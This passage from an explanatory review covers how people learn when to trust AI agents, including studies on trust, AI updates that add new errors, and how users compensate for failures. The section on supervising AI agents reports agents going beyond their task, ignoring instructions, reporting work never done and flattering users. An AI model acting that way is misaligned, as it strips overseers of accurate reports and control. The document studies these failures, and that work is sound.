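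He stood in a warm spot in a virtual landscape to collect heat, which he could turn into points. A cold wind blew roughly every 20 seconds, and he had to step away before it came. The agent tried to predict the wind and made his right-hand controller vibrate when it expected a gust. It started each five-minute trial with no prior knowledge. The vibration always meant "wind is coming", but at first it came too late to be useful.

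Brenneis and colleagues compared two agents that kept track of time differently. When the wind came at fixed intervals, one gave a useful warning after two gusts and the other after six or seven. With the fast learner, the participant began to wait for the warning vibration by the second or third gust. With the slow one, he relied on his own counting for the whole trial, even though its warnings had become useful by about the middle.

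That choice may have been reasonable, since his counting worked well enough when the wind was regular. When the wind's timing varied, he eventually moved after either agent's signal, though more readily with the fast learner. Brenneis and colleagues suggest that early experience with an agent may strongly influence trust.

He also found uses for the signal beyond obeying it. When a warning came too late to act on, he used it as a "checksum" to check his own count. When he trusted the agent, he sometimes stayed after the warning to collect a last bit of heat. He scored a point between the warning and the wind 14 times. Thirteen of those were with the fast learner, though its earlier warnings also gave him more time to try.

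Neither agent raised his total score significantly, although he spent less time in the wind with both agents when it blew regularly. He wrote in his notes that he could let his mind wander once he trusted the agent, a benefit the score would not measure.

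## What happens to a learned model when the task or the agent changes?

People who have learned how one agent behaves carry some of their expectations over to its next task, to other agents and to its next version. The clearest evidence that this can do harm comes from updates. In one experiment, updating an AI to a more accurate version lowered its teams' scores because the new version failed where people had learned to trust the old one.

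The parts of a learned model that a person should keep depend on whether the task or the agent has changed. Suppose an Overcooked player knows that an agent always delivers soup by one route and never gives way. If the same agent moves to a new kitchen, the route no longer matters, but the player should still expect it not to give way. If a new agent arrives in the old kitchen, the player's knowledge of the kitchen still applies, but the old agent's habits help predict the new agent's only if the two had similar training. If the developer updates the old agent, most of what the player knows probably still holds, but the player should recheck it, especially where they have stopped watching for mistakes.

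### Judging an AI subject by subject

For new tasks, the main question is whether people judge each of an agent's abilities separately or form one overall opinion. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a teammate, who was either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of them then saw both actual scores. The researchers used strong and weak teammates, and chose language models that scored about as well in each subject as the human teammates.

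To analyze the estimates, they adapted *item response theory*, a method for scoring tests. It treats a score as depending on

θ = a − d,

where a is the test taker's ability and d is the difficulty of the questions. Kelly and colleagues applied this to the scores people expected, so a became the ability that a person believed the teammate had. In one version of the model, each teammate had a single ability. In another, it had a separate ability for each subject.

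The version with separate abilities better predicted people's estimates for the last four sets. For AI teammates, it assigned those estimates a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for random guessing among the 13 possible scores. People therefore distinguished between subjects, but the small improvement suggests that one overall opinion explained much of what they expected.

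People also expected an AI's abilities to be more closely correlated than a person's. The actual scores of the human and AI teammates were about equally correlated across subjects, but people who had seen those scores still treated the AI's abilities as much more closely related. After the first round with a weak AI, they lowered their estimates of its ability in all four subjects, even though they had been underestimating it in math and video games. By the fourth and last round, their estimates still varied less between subjects than its actual scores did.

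Some of this caution was reasonable, because people had seen only three scores per subject before the last round. If a teammate gets about half the questions right, the average of three scores will typically be off by about one question, so it makes sense to give some weight to the teammate's overall performance. But people had equally noisy evidence about human teammates and still distinguished more between their abilities in different subjects.

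The AI's scores may also have been unusual for an AI. The researchers chose a model for each subject separately to match the human scores, which gave the "AI system" humanlike strengths and weaknesses. A single language model might have scored more evenly across subjects. The study shows that people were slow to stop expecting the AI to be about equally good at every subject, but it doesn't show that this expectation is wrong for AI in general. The expectation could help explain why people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues carried part of their belief about an assistant's accuracy from one task to the next.

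People without feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set, and another person to beat them by 0.8. With feedback, estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, people rated the strong AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally strong person.

Participants learned even less about themselves. The weak teammates scored about three questions lower than participants, but at the end participants still rated themselves about equal to them. Someone who knows exactly how good an agent is can still rely on it too much if they underrate themselves.

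### From one answer to the next question

Users of a language model often have to decide whether to trust it with a question unlike any they have asked before. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make this judgment the *human generalization function*. In their survey, people estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task.

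For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. A program trained on the responses predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These people seem to have generalized less than those in the trivia study, but they saw only one answer, which is much weaker evidence than a score on 12 questions.

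Vafa and colleagues show how people's generalizations can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic, so all its answers are right. Users of the second see it solve a hard calculus problem and start to trust it with all math. If they ask equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

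To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared people's predicted beliefs with the answers of eight language models. They scored each model by

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

averaged over questions and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and a larger α puts more weight on wrong answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, at 0.569. With α set for a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, while the others scored between 0.381 and 0.392.

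Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This is plausible because a model that is usually right gives people more successes to generalize from, but the measured differences between models are tiny. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on what people believe when the model is wrong. The scores imply that people gave every model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4 than for the weakest models. The researchers estimated this from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking of the models may be partly due to chance.

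### Easy for people, hard for the AI

People may also generalize badly because they assume that what is hard for them is also hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with 414 math problems from an international school test. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT solved it.

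When the share of people who had failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by about 3 points, compared with 6.5 points for a randomly chosen person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

This way of thinking can lead to an all-or-nothing choice. Someone who sees an AI beat people at hard problems may conclude that it has more ability, and so must beat them at easy ones too. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems to either a human or an AI. On the 30 easy problems, humans were right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On the 30 hard ones, humans were right 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. Assigning the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI would give the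 best result, with 72% right overall.

Some participants worked with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. The researchers described the AI to other participants as a "black box".

| Final choice | Humanlike AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, humans for easy ones | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |

Bad luck could account for some of the mistakes, because participants saw only the result of the option they had picked. If someone split the easy problems evenly between the AI and the humans, the AI would do at least as well as the humans by chance about 30% of the time, and giving it all the work would then look sensible. Chance should have affected both groups similarly, though, so the difference between them (p = 0.016) is better evidence that a humanlike appearance encouraged people to overuse the AI.

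The same assumption can make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. They showed parents and expecting parents useless answers to real questions. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but only 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones.

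People also project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This suggests that before people know an agent's quirks, they expect it to act as a person would.

### Starting again with a new agent

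*The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork* (Hafızoğlu and Sen, 2018) studied how people's experience with one agent affects their trust in the next. In its game, a person and an agent must together transcribe a set number of words, which rises from six in the first round to 14 in the fifth. Each decides how many to transcribe without knowing the other's choice. Every word has a cost, and the two split a reward only if they reach the required total.

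About half of the 200 participants first played with a reliable agent that always did at least half of the work. The others first played with one that sometimes did less than its share. Everyone then played five rounds with the same kind of new agent, which did half of the work in the first round and then tried to do exactly the work it predicted the person would leave undone.

| With the new agent | After a reliable agent | After an unreliable agent |
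|---|---|---|
| Trust after round 1 (out of 5) | 4.33 | 4.11 |
| Person's share of the work, round 2 | 53% | 59% |
| Person's share of the work, round 5 | 52% | 58% |
| Words done unnecessarily, whole game | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Person's earnings, whole game | 14.5 | 10.6 |

The difference in trust was small and shrank over the game, but people who had met the unreliable agent kept doing more of the work. Hafızoğlu and Sen attribute this to caution. The new agent's strategy probably helped sustain the difference in workload. When a cautious person did 58% of the work, an agent that predicted this correctly would do only 42%, and would look to that person like another partner that did less than its share. An agent that always did half would have given people a better chance to discover that their caution was unnecessary.

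It is less clear how much people carried over before they saw the new agent act. The only choice they made without evidence about the agent was how many words to do in the first round, and the groups did not differ significantly on that. They rated their trust only after seeing the agent's first contribution, and people with different earlier partners may have interpreted the same contribution differently.

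Trust is also only a general opinion, so the study doesn't show whether people expected the new agent to have the old one's specific habits, such as doing less when its partner did more. An Overcooked experiment could test this by introducing a second agent that takes a different route and checking whether players still avoid the corner the first agent used.

After one system fails, people may also distrust unrelated systems. Biswas and colleagues describe research by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. They also cite Manoli and colleagues, who found that people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more wary of AI systems in general, and that this effect was stronger than the equivalent one for humans. Some generalization is sensible if the systems share a developer or a training method, but users often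 don't know whether they do.

### When an update adds new errors

An update raises a different problem, because the agent looks the same and the user has good reason to rely on past experience. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, examined how updates affect people who have already learned when to trust an AI. They measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one,

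C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both get right) / (cases h₁ gets right).

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update adds no new errors. Accuracy and compatibility can move in opposite directions. Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the developer has two possible updates. Update A keeps all 80 right and fixes five errors. Update B fixes 18 errors but gets eight cases wrong that the old version got right. B is more accurate, at 90% compared with 85%, but its compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9, compared with 1 for A.

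The table shows how each would affect a user with the assembly-line payoffs (4 cents for accepting a right answer, −16 cents for accepting a wrong one). All amounts are averages per case.

| Version | Accuracy | Compatibility | User keeps the old mental model | User accepts everything | User learns the new error boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | – | 3.2 cents | 0 cents | 3.2 cents |
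| Update A | 85% | 100% | 3.2 cents | 1.0 cent | 3.4 cents |
| Update B | 90% | 90% | 1.6 cents | 2.0 cents | 3.6 cents |

Update B is the best version for a user who learns its error boundary, but it halves the earnings of an expert user who doesn't notice the change. That user would earn more by ignoring what they had learned and accepting every answer.

If compatibility fell below 80%, this user would lose money by trusting the AI where it used to be right. Compatibility can't fall that far if both versions are accurate enough. If the old version is right with probability p₁ and the new one with p₂, compatibility is at least (p₁ + p₂ − 1)/p₁, which is about 98% for an update from 95% to 98% accuracy. But even a few new errors can be dangerous if they occur in cases the user has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions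 for elderly patients, and then receives a version that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on those patients.

New errors do no harm when the user would have overridden the AI anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update *locally compatible* if it adds no errors in cases where a particular person trusts the AI. A developer with many users can't easily track each one's mental model, so the overall score is more practical.

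### Updating Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested updates on their assembly-line platform. Workers labeled 150 objects with help from an AI called Marvin. After 75 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin's failure rule stayed the same. For another, the rule became narrower, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously labeled correctly.

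The compatible update improved the teams' results. With the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their performance dropped and then stabilized again as workers learned the new rule.

A rough calculation shows why the drop could be steep. If none of the new failures overlapped with the old ones, Marvin would have mislabeled 15% of all objects in situations where workers had learned to trust it. A worker who kept to the old rule would have earned an average of 0.2 cents per object instead of 3.2. About 11 of the 75 rounds would have exposed the change, because anyone who accepted Marvin's label in those rounds would have immediately lost 16 cents. Outside the laboratory, users may not find out so quickly that an answer was wrong, so they could keep the old habit much longer.

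People have more trouble noticing that an update fixed an error than that it introduced one. A worker who overrides Marvin, the AI teammate, on every blue square gets no penalty for continuing to do so after an update makes Marvin right about the large ones.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in the hospital and loan defaults. The programs trained on more data performed better overall, but their compatibility with the earlier versions ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. These programs were fairly weak, and two highly accurate versions could not have scored that low.

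To improve compatibility, the researchers changed what training penalizes. If L is the usual penalty for a bad prediction, the new penalty is

L + λD,

where D equals L in cases the old version got right and zero in all others. With λ = 1, a new error costs twice as much as an error the old version also made. Raising λ makes the program more compatible and eventually less accurate, but Bansal and colleagues found that developers could usually gain some compatibility for little loss of accuracy.

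### What changes when a language model is updated

Updates to language models also add errors. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small open-weight models. They counted *negative flips*, questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. The share of the old version's correct answers that flip is 1 − C, so their results also measure compatibility.

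Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in five updates within the same model families. But on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. On another set, each failed 17 to 40 of 121 to 296. Compatibility, the share of previously solved problems that the new version still solved, was therefore at most 92% on the first set and 94% on the second. The new failures can include questions that look easy to a person. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, an old version of the Qwen model correctly chose the blue whale, but the new version chose the howler monkey.

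Sheng and Lu found that users could only sometimes predict these failures by being careful with questions that were hard for the old version. On multiple-choice questions, negative flips were more common where the old version had been less confident, but the relationship was weaker in math and weaker still in programming. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In the three cases they highlight, this repaired some flips, but only one case showed a clear net gain, because the old version failed on some requests that the new one could handle.

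An update can also change a model's habits that are unrelated to whether its answers are correct. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared how well versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met requirements, some stated in the prompt and some not. Behavior stayed stable or improved in most cases but got worse in 22.9% of them. Large declines were almost twice as common for unstated requirements. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely, on average, to write easy-to-skim responses.

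Learned quirks are likely to matter when users leave requirements unstated. A user who has noticed that a model always writes short, skimmable answers has no reason to ask for them, and so relies on a habit the next version may not have. Asking explicitly for what matters most should make the user's mental model more likely to still be accurate after an update.

Even a minor update can change a model's behavior. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Minor updates within a generation tended to preserve more of the old version's correct judgments than larger updates did, but the prompt also mattered. In nearly all the model families, updates lost more correct judgments when the prompt led the model through a rigid series of steps than when it was simpler, possibly because a change in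 any one step could alter the result.

These comparisons measured the models' behavior but not users' responses to it. To find out how much an update impairs users' ability to predict a model's failures, researchers could ask regular users to forecast them before the update, just after it and again some weeks later. Including both cases the update fixed and cases it broke would show whether people regain trust more slowly than they lose it.

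## When do people compensate for an agent instead of trusting it?

People compensate for an agent when they expect it to fail and can think of a better option than letting it fail. Someone who knows only that an agent is unreliable has good reason to stop using it, while someone who knows what makes it fail can often prevent the failure. The clearest example is a StarCraft experiment, though its published account gives few numbers. But knowing about an agent's flaws doesn't always help. In an experiment with two AI advisers that contradicted each other, people who knew about the problem checked less and made worse decisions than people who didn't.

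### Four options and their costs

The basic reliance rule compares accepting an agent's action with acting alone. A player who will work with the same agent many times has four options:

- *Rely.* Let the agent act every time.
- *Override.* Watch for cases where the agent is likely to fail, and handle those yourself.
- *Take over.* Do the subtask yourself every time.
- *Steer.* Watch for the same cases, but change the situation so that the agent succeeds.

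Suppose an Overcooked agent delivers the soups and gets stuck on a share q of its deliveries. The player loses 30 seconds each time it gets stuck. Watching for signs of trouble takes 1 second per delivery. Stepping in to make a delivery takes 8 seconds, because the player has to drop what they are doing. A player who makes every delivery needs only 6 seconds for each, because they can plan for it. Steering the agent, for example by moving out of its way, takes s seconds.

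If the player can foresee every failure, they lose an average of 30q seconds per delivery by relying on the agent, 1 + 8q by overriding it, 6 by taking over and 1 + sq by steering it. The table gives the time lost in seconds, and each option loses the least time in one row.

| Agent gets stuck | Time to steer | Rely | Override | Take over | Steer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.0 | Rely |
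| 25% | 2 | 7.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | Steer |
| 25% | 12 | 7.5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | Override |
| 75% | 12 | 22.5 | 7 | 6 | 10 | Take over |

When failures are rare, watching the agent for even one second takes more time than the failures do. When failures are common, the choice between steering the agent and overriding it depends on whether preventing a failure is quicker than doing the job oneself. If the agent fails most of the time, it isn't worth watching.

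People waste more than 5 seconds per delivery when they take over from the agent that gets stuck 2% of the time, and more than 16 seconds when they rely on the one that gets stuck 75% of the time.

### Why a vague model favors taking over

Suppose the player in the second row knows that the agent gets stuck a quarter of the time, but not when. Stepping in at random takes 8 seconds per delivery and saves an average of only 7.5. The player could also guess which of five equally likely causes is responsible and guard against it on every delivery. Guarding takes 2 seconds and prevents a fifth of the failures on average, and the remaining failures take another 6 seconds per delivery, for a total of 8. Taking over takes 6 seconds, so it is the best choice for this player. Someone who knew the cause could steer instead, which would take 1.5 seconds.

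Taking over also stops the player from learning about the agent, because the player no longer sees it make deliveries. When many deliveries remain, the player would do better to test the causes one at a time, moving to the next as soon as the agent gets stuck. Guarding against a wrong cause lasts about four deliveries on average and takes about 14 seconds longer than taking over would. Finding the right cause saves 4.5 seconds on every later delivery, or 450 seconds over 100 deliveries.

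Steering also requires knowing what causes a failure, whereas overriding requires only a sign that one is coming. Suppose the agent gets stuck when the player stands in a corner, and the player usually stands there just after filling the pot. A player who had noticed only that the agent gets stuck after the pot is filled would know when to step in, but filling the pot later would not prevent the failure.

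### Hidden failures in StarCraft

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe an experiment that gave players all four options in the strategy game StarCraft II. It was part of an explainable AI program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. On a custom map, two groups of five marines defend a base against three enemies with 100, 200 and 300 health points. The player can control both groups or hand one to an AI agent. After each wave of enemies, every surviving marine earns 20 points and the supply depot earns up to 100, so the maximum score per wave is 300.

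An early version had limited success because the agent would have needed more kinds of behavior than a nonexpert could learn about in an hour. In the final study, the researchers gave their agents hidden failure triggers, which made an agent stop attacking and just move toward the enemy. One trigger was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of marines. Others used different combinations of position, health and number of units. The agents did badly in about a third of the waves.

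The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II. The researchers measured how they did alone, with an agent, and with an agent after studying explanations of its recorded moves. Each explanation described what would have changed the agent's decision. In an example from XAITK's software documentation, *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the agent would have gone to a different place if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen.

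After the explanations, players understood the agents better, scored higher and were better at choosing when to use them. Players who understood the trigger in the bottom left also often used their own marines to draw enemies out of that area, so that the agent kept fighting. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement in players' understanding or scores without the explanations.

This trigger required both an odd number of marines and an enemy in the bottom left, so a player could avoid it by changing either one. Changing the number of marines would have meant losing a marine and 20 points, while luring the enemies away took only some time and attention. A player didn't need to know about the odd number to do this. Someone who believed that the agent failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left would sometimes lure enemies away needlessly, but the agent would still succeed.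 Overriding the agent because of the same belief would be more wasteful. If odd and even numbers were equally common, half of the overrides would take work away from an agent that was about to do it well. A player can therefore steer an agent with an incomplete understanding of its failures, as long as that understanding includes one condition the player can change.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the paper shows the results in charts and does not state how many people took part. It says the full findings appear elsewhere but gives no reference. Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL*, a summary by the company that led the project, also reports more selective use of the agent and higher scores, without giving numbers. Players had also had more practice by the time they had seen the explanations. An experimenter had led them through several, asking them to read each one aloud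 and reflect on it, so some of the benefit may have come from the time spent thinking about the agent.

### Players who gave up or rejected the explanation

Several players called the agent "terrible" and were reluctant to use it, much like the players who gave up on their Hanabi partner. Druce and colleagues think these players expected the agent to be as reliable as commercial game AI, whose developers make sure it rarely does anything strange.

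Their refusal may have been reasonable. Suppose the agent lost all five of its marines each time it failed and none otherwise. It would lose 100 points in a third of the waves, or about 33 per wave on average. A player who lost fewer points than that by controlling both groups would be right to refuse, unless they could learn what triggered the failures. A less skilled player would do better to use the agent, since it worked about two-thirds of the time.

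Other players understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they couldn't think of a reason why a person would fail that way. The researchers had chosen the trigger arbitrarily, so there was no such reason. Many players also described the agent as if it were human, saying, for example, that it was scared of big enemies. One player thought the agent went for the biggest enemy and said he had to "bail him out", but it may just have been attacking the nearest one. A player who believed this would prepare to help whenever a big enemy appeared, whether or not the agent was about to fail.

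### Testing and restricting a chess partner

Players can also learn about an agent by choosing what to let it do. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, using hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner (the "brain") names a type of piece and the other (the "hand") chooses a move with it. On every turn, the human player chose a role and the AI took the other.

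The player and the AI share control of each move. In the brain role, the player names a type of piece, such as a pawn, and the AI chooses a move with it. In the hand role, the AI names the type of piece and the player chooses the move.

The 21 participants came from a local chess club and had ratings from 400 to 2200. After some practice positions, each played one full game with an AI that imitates human players rated 1500, an intermediate club level. They didn't know how strong it was. Over 1,167 moves, they switched roles 405 times.

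Some players deliberately tried to limit the AI's mistakes. After the AI lost a knight with an early move, one chose to be the brain to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another named pieces that the AI could move without losing anything valuable. Others took the hand role to save effort, since the AI's choice of piece left them with fewer moves to consider.

A few players tested the AI by choosing roles on turns where the right move was obvious and watching what it did. One took the hand role when a piece was under threat, to see whether the AI would name that piece. This carried some risk, because the player could not have moved the threatened piece to safety if the AI had named another type of piece.

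Easy tests like this are better at exposing a weak partner than at confirming a strong one. If a strong partner names the right piece 95% of the time and a weak one 60%, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the partner is strong by only about 1.6, while a wrong answer multiplies the odds that it is weak by 8. Passing an easy test is also weak evidence of how the partner will do in the complicated positions where a player most needs help.

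Players made worse moves after switching roles. According to a chess engine, moves after a switch lost an average of 0.79 pawns, compared with 0.60 when the player kept the same role. After allowing for differences between players, the loss was about 29% larger after a switch. Switching may not have caused the worse moves, though. Players looked around the board more before they switched, so they may have switched when they were unsure what to do. Nargund and colleagues found no significant difference in how critical the positions were beforehand (p = 0.126), but this doesn't rule out a difference in how confusing they were.

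Before the game, 13 of the 21 players said they would rather be the brain with a partner of similar or lower strength, and 14 said they would rather be the hand with a stronger one. The AI was stronger than some players and weaker than others. Comparing each player's roles late in the game with the gap between their rating and the AI's would therefore test whether players had worked out how good their partner was.

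### When the agent works on its own

Watching the AI takes little time in chess, where it makes one choice per turn. It can take far longer when an AI agent has a long task, such as changing a computer program. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), one user complains that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work. In the delivery example, once watching takes more than 6 seconds, taking over is at least as good as overriding or steering.

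A user can avoid much of this effort by first giving the agent a standing instruction or limiting what it may do. Writing an instruction takes time once and can prevent failures in many later tasks.

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from online communities about AI agents and used them to define 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, going beyond the task or reporting work the agent never did. They then gave each of 73 experienced users short scenarios about five of these kinds and asked how they would respond.

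The researchers sorted most of the longer-term responses into changing the agent's instructions, restricting its permissions and checking its work. Among people who had experienced the failure in question, changing the instructions was the most common, at 36% of the measures they described. People tended to restrict permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority, and to check its work when it had given a false account of what it did. Checking is sensible in that case because an agent that misreports its work may also wrongly report that it followed a new instruction.

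Two users had each thrown away the agent's work once, and one of them then redid the job by hand. Both considered the failure minor and said they would delegate again, but they changed how they worked with the agent. The one who redid the job began to set explicit limits on each task and review every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. The other began to agree on a design with the agent before letting it write any code.

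People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who only thought it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate afterward. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the people with experience knew practical remedies. But the study recruited frequent users of agents, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using them after a bad failure. The participants who had experienced failures may also have had milder ones than the others imagined.

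Users can only compensate for failures they notice and remember. People tended to rate the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 kinds). When asked to recall a failure before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

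### When knowing more leads to less checking

Better knowledge of an AI apparently led to better decisions in the StarCraft study, but Narayanan and Feigh found a less encouraging result in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*. They asked 80 people to place food and a generator on maps of a storm-struck city, with advice from two AI agents. Each agent also supplied a map that combined information about flooding and no-go areas. Both agents gave good advice only half the time.

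For half of the participants, the two agents processed the shared information differently, so their maps could conflict. Only some of these participants received an explanation of the inconsistency and its effect on the maps. Over 12 tasks, those without it made better decisions on average (p < 0.01). They also looked at more of the information and took longer. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflicting maps made this group more vigilant, while the explanation gave the other group an "illusion of understanding".

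People with the explanation agreed with the agents more often, but they were no better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. They knew from the explanation what kind of problem to expect, but not which map would be wrong in a given task. They checked less even though they still needed to check each time.

The study doesn't establish that people with the explanation would eventually have caught up with the others. Narayanan and Feigh emphasize that people with the explanation improved significantly over the 12 tasks, by about 1.0 percentage point per task, while the others' improvement of about 0.6 points per task was not significant. But both estimates have a margin of about 0.4 points, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

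The explanation looked more useful when the agents agreed. Their maps were then identical, and wrong in half of the tasks, so people could not find errors by comparing them. People with the explanation again checked less and decided faster, and their decisions were about as good as those of people without it (p = 0.84).

People can also come to accept an AI more without getting much better at predicting it. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an explanation display on 18 people who watched agents play the video game Amidar. The agents seemed to dodge enemies skillfully, but an agent did worse when the researchers removed an enemy, because it had learned to use the enemies as cues for its moves. People with the display rated the system as more useful (4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.7;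 p = 0.03), but were only slightly better at predicting how well the agents would do from a given position. With so few people, the study could have missed a real improvement in prediction. Still, accepting an agent more without predicting it better can lead people to rely on it where it fails.

### How much caution is too much?

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues measured caution by having people bid for the chance to earn 50 cents with an AI tool. If they expected the tool to do as well as it had in the demonstration, they should have bid up to 45 cents after seeing one error in ten attempts, and up to 25 cents after seeing five. On average, they bid 18 cents less than that after one error and 4 cents less after five. People were therefore most cautious, relative to what they had seen, about the tool that had worked best.

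This caution cost people fairly little money, and it was partly reasonable because they had to write their own prompts. If prices were spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents, someone with a 90% chance of success would gain an average of 20 cents per task by bidding 45 cents, and 17 cents by bidding 18 cents less. With a 50% chance of success, bidding 18 cents too much or too little would cost the same 3 cents.

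Errors on easy diagrams had no clear effect on bids compared with errors on hard ones, but they had slightly more effect on people's general opinion of how useful AI would be to them (p = 0.036). People's opinions can change without a measurable change in reliance, even though beliefs about an agent's accuracy usually help predict whether people delegate to it.

In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) suggest why some studies find so much distrust of AI. In well-known experiments, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it outperformed humans. But they decided only once whether to use it, and did not see the consequences. They might have correctly lowered their opinion of the algorithm without realizing that they would do even worse themselves.

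In an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, described by Steyvers and Kumar, however, people who made many such decisions did nearly as well as the best possible strategy. They took account of their own confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. People in the diagram experiment also bid repeatedly, but they saw none of their results until the end, so they could not find out that they were being too cautious.

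To find out whether people more often compensate needlessly or rely on the agent wrongly, researchers need to count both mistakes. This is harder when players steer. If a StarCraft player lures the enemies away and the agent then fights well, researchers can't tell whether it would have failed without the help. With a fixed agent, they could restart the wave from just before the player intervened and leave the enemies where they were. Suppose a player steers in 30 of 100 waves, the agent would have failed in only 20 of those, and it fails in 5 waves where the player did nothing. The player has then compensated needlessly 10 times and relied on the agent wrongly 5 times. If steering takes 2 seconds and a failure loses 30, as in the delivery example, the needless steering would take 20 seconds and the failures would lose 150.

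## Can people be taught an agent's failures before they meet them?

Telling people where an agent fails can help them avoid mistakes if they can recognize those cases and know how to respond. For example, the assembly-line worker needed about 45 rounds to learn that Marvin, the AI, failed on small circles, but could have read that rule in a few seconds.

In a small Hanabi experiment in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, ten people each played one game with an agent after reading its convention, and one with a similar agent whose convention they had to work out. Teams averaged 18.7 points when the person knew the convention and 7.8 when they did not. They lost all three lives in one of the ten games with the convention and six of the ten without it. A lost game scores zero, so the games they finished averaged about 20.8 and 19.5 points. Nearly all of the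 benefit therefore came from losing fewer games, because people who had read the convention didn't have to discover it by playing the wrong cards.

People could read these agents' convention because the researchers had trained the agents to follow a written instruction. With most agents, someone has to find the patterns in their behavior before people can be taught them.

### From errors to lessons

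Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had people work out an AI's failures for themselves. Online workers answered questions about text passages with the AI's help, on examples the researchers had chosen to show its strengths and weaknesses. After each example, the workers saw whether the AI had been right, looked at similar cases and wrote themselves a lesson. About half correctly worked out where the AI went wrong. They did better afterward, though they may have been better at the task to begin with.

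Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the descriptions. Their process has five steps:

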